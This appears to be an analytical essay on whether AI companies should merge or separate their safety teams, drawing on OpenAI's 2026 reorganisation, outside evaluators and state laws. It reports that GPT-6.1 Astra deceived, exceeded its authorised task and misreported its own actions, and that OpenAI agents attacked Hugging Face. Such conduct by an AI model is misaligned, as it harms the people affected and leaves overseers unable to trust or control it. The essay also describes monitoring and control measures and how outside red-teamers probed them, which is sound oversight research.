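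OpenAI estimated that the monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and wrote.

Superalignment had struggled to get computing power because managers could refuse its requests. Now, a researcher who wants to train one of the most capable models with tools must run the monitors. This requirement is closer to the security rules that outlasted Microsoft's central security team than to anything in OpenAI's organisation chart, and it should be harder to cut quietly.

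The interruption to Astra was short. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the critical level and described the stronger safeguards it needed. The company launched it as GPT-6 Astra early that month, about four weeks after the August warning. Two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, followed within weeks, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

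### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had shown a high level of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

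Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and the other of how it reported its own actions. Both faults were more serious because people expected the model to be especially good at working without help. Someone who leaves an agent alone for a day relies on it to keep to the job and give an honest account of what it did.

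This is the best evidence against the critics' prediction. A safety organisation inside research found a fault, and the company gave up a major launch a few weeks before it was due. The August slowdown followed from a rule about a dangerous capability, but GPT-6.1 failed because of its behaviour, which the framework does not usually cover. OpenAI had written in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, and it apparently used one here. Having the head of alignment in charge of safety may have helped such findings influence launch decisions.

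But Jain's public explanation of the decision does not prove that she made it. Under the framework, company leaders decide, and they may have had their own reasons. The decision also gives Chen's argument little support. He wanted safety staff to shape models early, but OpenAI stopped this one late, through the kind of final check that a separate team could also have performed. It may be unfair to judge his argument by this case, because the merger was less than three months old and may have come too late to affect how OpenAI trained the model.

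In August TNW had proposed judging the new arrangement by whether OpenAI announced its next pause itself or somebody else discovered it. A newspaper reported the pause first, but OpenAI confirmed the story within hours and gave specific reasons.

The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter. The cancellation therefore set it back a month or two, not a whole generation of models. Researchers may have repaired the faults quickly, which would fit Chen's account of what a merged team can do. Or commercial pressure for a replacement may have made the next model's faults easier to accept. Comparing the two models' scores on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed would help decide between these explanations.

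### What else changed that summer

None of these decisions shows what effect the new reporting line had by itself, because too much else changed at the same time. The Hugging Face incident came within days of the merger, and OpenAI gave it as one of the main reasons for slowing down. Almost any safety organisation would have had more influence just after its company's agents had attacked another business.

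The August decision also relied on a framework that OpenAI had written in 2023 and revised in 2025. OpenAI evaluated Astra in the first days of August, barely a week after the reported break-up of Preparedness, so the testers had probably prepared much of the evaluation under the old structure. The episode is good evidence that a written rule can survive a reorganisation, but it provides little evidence of how well the team's replacement works.

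Outside pressure was also growing. The American government was working on a process for reviewing advanced models before release, and OpenAI told the White House in advance about the delay to Astra. Forty-two state attorneys general were investigating the company over advertising, user data and internal policies. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors want new products, but another attack by OpenAI's agents just before the sale would have been very expensive.

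OpenAI also faced pressure from its staff. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported in September that Sam Altman had used a meeting of all employees to discuss a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. This followed resignations and public warnings from former researchers. OpenAI was also short of computing power because so many people were using Astra, and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. It therefore had less to lose by postponing a model than a company with spare capacity would.

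Four safety leaders left OpenAI in about two months: Achiam, Agarwal, Heidecke and then, in August, Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Losing that many leaders so quickly would weaken any safety organisation, but it doesn't show that the four objected to the merger. By Business Insider's count, twelve executives had left OpenAI in 2026, including the heads of revenue and applications, and Axios attributed the changes mainly to a new business strategy.

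No earlier OpenAI model had reached the critical level, so nobody knows how the company would have handled Astra under the old structure. Outsiders can see when OpenAI stops a launch, but not when one goes ahead despite safety staff's objections. How often leaders rejected the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations before and after July would be better evidence of the staff's power than the two decisions that became public.

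### Rules for any reporting line

Since September OpenAI has emphasized procedures more than teams. On the day the GPT-6.1 news broke, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and is still working on a framework for them.

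A binding rule of this kind would answer part of the critics' objection, because training would stop by default unless someone made the case for continuing, and safety staff would no longer have to win an argument for delay. The conflict of interest would remain, though, if Glaese or Chen judged the documents and could accept a weak case for a model that their own researchers had built.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, groups safeguards by stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. When employees start using a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After public release, it guards against misuse and misalignment. Models train without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can halt the output of research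 jobs within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

In this sequence, containment is mostly security work, the tests before wider use are mostly alignment work, and much of the protection after release is trust and safety work. No stage is devoted to fairness or the wider social effects of AI, the main concerns of responsible AI teams. A single chain of command suits this process because each group has to hand a model to the next. OpenAI's earlier division between Preparedness and Safety Systems had left such a handover between separate teams.

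By early December OpenAI was asking for rules that would also cover its competitors. In a company post, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each successive threshold, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The two did not specify where the threshold should lie or how a developer would pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI said its own pauses in training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage, and argued that a laboratory holding back alone can fall behind.

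In September, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gave OpenAI credit for withholding the model but objected that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Moving Jain's teams out of research would not meet that objection, because the head of either reporting line works for OpenAI.

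## Has merging or separation served catastrophic-risk work?

Any judgement of whether a reorganisation helped has to rely on indirect measures, because nobody can count the catastrophes a safety team prevented, and so far there may have been none to prevent.

Six measures help show whether a merger or separation has served catastrophic-risk work. The first is whether the team received the computing power and staff the company promised. The second is whether its testers can examine models before release, while developers can still change them. The third is whether someone responsible for safety can delay a release. The fourth is whether researchers can publish results their employer dislikes, because otherwise outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. The fifth is staff retention, since a new recruit can't quickly replace someone who remembers how earlier models failed. The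 sixth is whether the company's own staff find serious problems before outsiders do.

Whether staff find problems before outsiders do is the measure closest to what the public cares about. It is biased, though, because faults that outsiders find usually become public, while those that staff quietly fix do not. Retention is also an ambiguous measure, because safety researchers leave for better pay or more interesting work as well as in protest.

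### The case for merging

Much catastrophic-risk work is the same as everyday abuse prevention. A company can use the same monitoring, alarms and access controls to stop an abusive customer or a misbehaving AI agent, and building them once costs less than building them twice. Staff who ban fraudsters every day also keep these systems in working order, whereas a team that only watches for bioterrorists may go years without using them.

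Merging teams also removes boundaries where warnings can get lost. Merging two of four teams cuts the number of pairs that have to keep each other informed from six to three. Before the Hugging Face break-in, apparently nobody at OpenAI combined the security evidence about its agents with the alignment evidence.

When a safety team tests a model also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, was writing about outside testers, but an internal team that tests each model only at the end of development has the same problem.

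But a merged team also handles common abuse and rare catastrophic threats in the same queue. Thousands of people may report fraud and harassment every week, and a manager can measure how fast staff respond. Suppose someone makes a serious attempt to build a biological weapon with the company's model once every ten years. A manager who reviews results every quarter would see no such attempt in about 39 quarters out of 40, and the investigators assigned to them would look idle. Moving those investigators to fraud could be a terrible decision even though it would improve the team's figures almost every quarter.

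There is less public evidence of this crowding out than one might expect. In some recent reorganisations, work on severe risks has displaced work on everyday ones. OpenAI's 2026 sequence of safeguards, for example, has no stage for fairness. Work on severe risks has lost out more visibly to products, as Superalignment's researchers found when they asked for computing power. The worry remains reasonable, though, because a manager can reassign investigators one at a time, which gives journalists little to report.

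### The case for separation

Some alignment research concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so no product manager will ask for it. A separate team can hire people for this work and keep them on it through several product launches. Separation also protects testers' judgment, because a tester whose manager has to ship the model has a reason to interpret an ambiguous result favorably. When a model's test results are close to a danger threshold, it helps if one identifiable person has to say whether the model has crossed it and everyone else knows whom to tell.

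Separation alone does not secure any of this. Superalignment had its own leaders, agenda and published budget, but still received only a small fraction of the promised computing power. A separate team can also lose sight of what it is supposed to judge, as some of the 90 people Google moved to global affairs feared. Naming an owner has limits too. Preparedness had a named head for much of its existence, but he could only make recommendations. If leaders can ignore those recommendations, his main role after an accident may be to take the blame.

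The arguments for merging and for separation are mostly about different jobs, so they conflict less than they seem to. Researchers who want to change how a model learns should be close to the people training it. The person who decides whether the model is safe enough to release should not share the training team's deadline. A company could put its alignment researchers in the research division and still give the release decision to someone outside it.

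### The companies compared

The scores below are rough judgments. "Unknown" means that public evidence does not settle the question. Twitter is left out because its teams did little work on catastrophic risk.

| Arrangement | Resources against promises | Access to unreleased models | Power to delay a release | Freedom to publish | Retention | Found problems first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Superalignment as a separate team, 2023–24 | Poor: far below the promised 20% of compute | Unknown | None | Partial: published research, but exit agreements deterred critics | Poor: both leaders left | Unknown |
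| OpenAI: Preparedness as a separate team, 2023–26 | Unknown | Good | Weak: it advised and leaders decided | Unknown | Poor: three heads and a long vacancy | Unknown |
| OpenAI: safety teams under research, since July 2026 | Unknown | Good | Partial: leaders slowed one model and shelved another | Disputed: detailed company reports, but staff fear speaking | Poor: four leaders left and OpenAI fired three staff | Mixed: yes for GPT-6.1, no for Hugging Face |
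| Google: responsibility staff in DeepMind, 2024–26 | Unknown | Good, by Google's account | Weak: a council advised | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google: responsibility staff in global affairs, since September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic: specialised teams with shared targets, to 2026 | Unknown | Good | Partial: the chief executive and a policy officer usually decide | Partial: candid reports, written by the company | Unknown | Mixed: staff found their models' intrusions late and missed a filter gap for 11 months |
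| Microsoft: central office with staff in each division, since 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Mixed: compulsory reviews, but a witness said Bing bypassed one in India | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta: staff dispersed to product groups, since 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

More than half of the 48 entries are unknown, and neither merged nor separate teams have clearly done better on the rest. A separate team has the worst score for resources. The best evidence that safety findings can stop a launch comes from a merged organisation at OpenAI, which shelved a model in September 2026, but that organisation also has one of the worst records for keeping staff. Access to unreleased models was good in both arrangements, so merging may matter less for access than its supporters think.

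The resources column contains especially little information because companies rarely promise a safety team a specific amount of any resource. A company that makes no such promise can't break one, so the worst rating it can get in such a table is "unknown".

### Departures, deadlines and leaks

These cases are also hard to interpret because leaders often left at about the time their teams changed. Most sources said Superalignment's shortage of computing power grew worse without Ilya Sutskever, so the team may have depended on him more than on its place in the company. But leaders may also resign because of a reorganisation, and treating such a departure as a separate cause would make the reorganisation look less harmful than it was.

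Commercial pressure also makes it hard to judge the effect of merging or separating teams. Companies tend to reorganise when they are in a hurry, and a company in a hurry may overrule its safety staff under any structure. Alarm over a security incident can instead strengthen safety staff, as the Hugging Face break-in probably did for OpenAI's newly merged teams.

The evidence also relies on leaks. People who leave angry have more reason to talk than people who are content, and confidentiality agreements keep many in both groups from talking. OpenAI's firing of three safety employees around the end of September 2026 shows how little an outsider can establish. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's inquiry into it. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager who had coined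 the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak said the company told him, only orally, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing company secrets. Wang said OpenAI had fired her for opening an executive's email, using access she had once needed for recruiting and had asked IT to remove.

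According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI replied that each of the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI agreed with the three employees' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals, but it hasn't published specifics, and the three wrote that their colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would make it harder for evaluators to get information from employees, even if all three dismissals were fair.

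### Evidence from spaceflight and banking

Older industries have argued over the same question for longer. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during the launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights that returned safely, and NASA had gradually come to see such strikes as a maintenance problem.

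The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the managers responsible for the shuttle's cost and schedule also controlled its technical requirements and could waive them. The safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding. The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority that would control the requirements, have sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

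The power to decide what counts as an anomaly would have been useful at OpenAI in June 2026, when on-call staff accepted the agents' behaviour as normal for a hacking test, much as NASA's managers had grown used to foam strikes. The Columbia accident board's proposal also shows that an independent authority can stay close to the engineering. The authority would consist of engineers who understood the shuttle but were independent of its schedule.

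The comparison is limited because no developer can yet write a requirement for a model's honesty that is as exact as a shuttle's written tolerances for temperature, pressure and impact. Those tolerances let an authority tell when someone is asking for an exception. Frontier safety frameworks are the nearest equivalent, but companies can rewrite their own frameworks.

Banks divide risk duties under the three-lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The people who take risks, such as traders, manage them from day to day. Risk and compliance officers set limits and challenge the traders. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board of directors. The collapse of the British bank Barings in 1995 shows why banks separate these duties. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, also ran the office that settled his trades, and he used it to hide losses that reached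 £827 million.

Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed in 2022 that AI companies adopt the model. Research and product teams would take the traders' place, risk, legal and compliance staff would challenge them, and internal auditors would check the whole system. He argued that this could expose gaps in coverage and help directors supervise managers. Under such a scheme, people who train models to refuse requests or who build classifiers could stay close to the developers, but the people who judge their results would need to report to someone else. Since July 2026, OpenAI has had both jobs under the same research executives.

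Banking's experience with the model gives reasons for caution as well as for adopting it. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security, because risk and compliance officers often lacked the status to challenge traders. Responsible AI staff in the 2010s had much the same complaint. A sound organizational structure does little if the staff responsible for oversight can't block decisions.

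### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

If no internal arrangement can be fully independent, a company can bring in people who don't work for it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. On 15 October the company announced that a METR team had started. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should have relevant expertise and hold no shares in the company they assess. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that there were six evaluators and that Anthropic could not veto what they published.

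The company can still remove details from an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had until late 2025. METR could freely publish its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

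This is a sensible reason, and a year earlier METR (2025) had judged that Anthropic's redactions to another report were justified on balance. But as models get better at AI research, evidence of danger becomes harder to separate from commercially valuable evidence, because both describe what makes the models improve. METR at least had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers know they are taking METR's word for much of the argument.

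In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. METR has acknowledged the social ties.

METR's published work is some defence against the charge that it is too friendly to AI companies, since METR had already found that one Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also does not appear short of money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The point about authority is harder to answer, because an AI company could decline to renew an evaluator's access after an unwelcome report, whereas a bank can't send a government supervisor home for writing one. METR has acknowledged, in connection with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, that its need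 for good relations with companies shaped the work.

Outsiders have found problems that employees missed. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Staff from METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. These exercises needed only one or two people for a few weeks, which suggests that having few people is less of a problem for investigating a narrow question than for supervising a whole company.

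Deep access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Every outside organisation that holds a developer's secrets gives attackers another place to steal them, so security teams have good reason to restrict evaluators, though a company could also use security as an excuse.

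### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but the programme OpenAI announced on 16 November gave them less access than that. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four organisations, each assessing its own subject.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to test whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, another nonprofit, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's part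 looked much like contract work. He welcomed the programme as a whole because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but said it did not meet Altman's pledge.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce likewise writes that its terms of access are "not comparable" to those of an employee. Its staff have access for six weeks from early December, and OpenAI approves each staff member in advance. They can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce accepts no payment apart from computing costs, equipment and desks, and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

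The limits on publication are more serious. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact any non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish anything about models that exist only inside OpenAI. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. If Transluce found that a similar model was dangerous, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report.

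Transluce's full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee without going through the executives whose work it is assessing. Because the committee can delay a release, this route may matter more than the public report.

Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it in another way, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantial conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing",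 but that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to them at all and none could read the company's internal messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to more people. That is fair for a pilot, but an employee who watched the company fire METR's main contact in the autumn may hesitate to describe a problem while OpenAI is present.

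### Whistleblowers in California, auditors in Illinois

State laws give employees some rights that a company can't withdraw. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company, such as their managers. If the company retaliates, they can sue and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

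How a company organises its teams affects who gets this protection. A moderator or fairness researcher who discovers the same danger may not qualify, because managing such risks isn't part of their job. The law also does not list private evaluators, such as METR, among those an employee may report to, so it would probably not protect someone who told METR more than the company allowed.

Illinois goes further on inspection by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Whistleblower protections begin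 a year earlier (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but employees cannot bring their own lawsuits under the act.

Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even the larger fine is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue. A published report that a company broke its own safety rules may hurt it more than the fine.

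The auditor checks whether each developer followed a safety framework that the developer wrote itself. A company can therefore make the audit easier to pass by promising less, although it must publish and justify any important change within 30 days. Fines would not fix this weakness. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a framework that lets the chief executive overrule every safety team.
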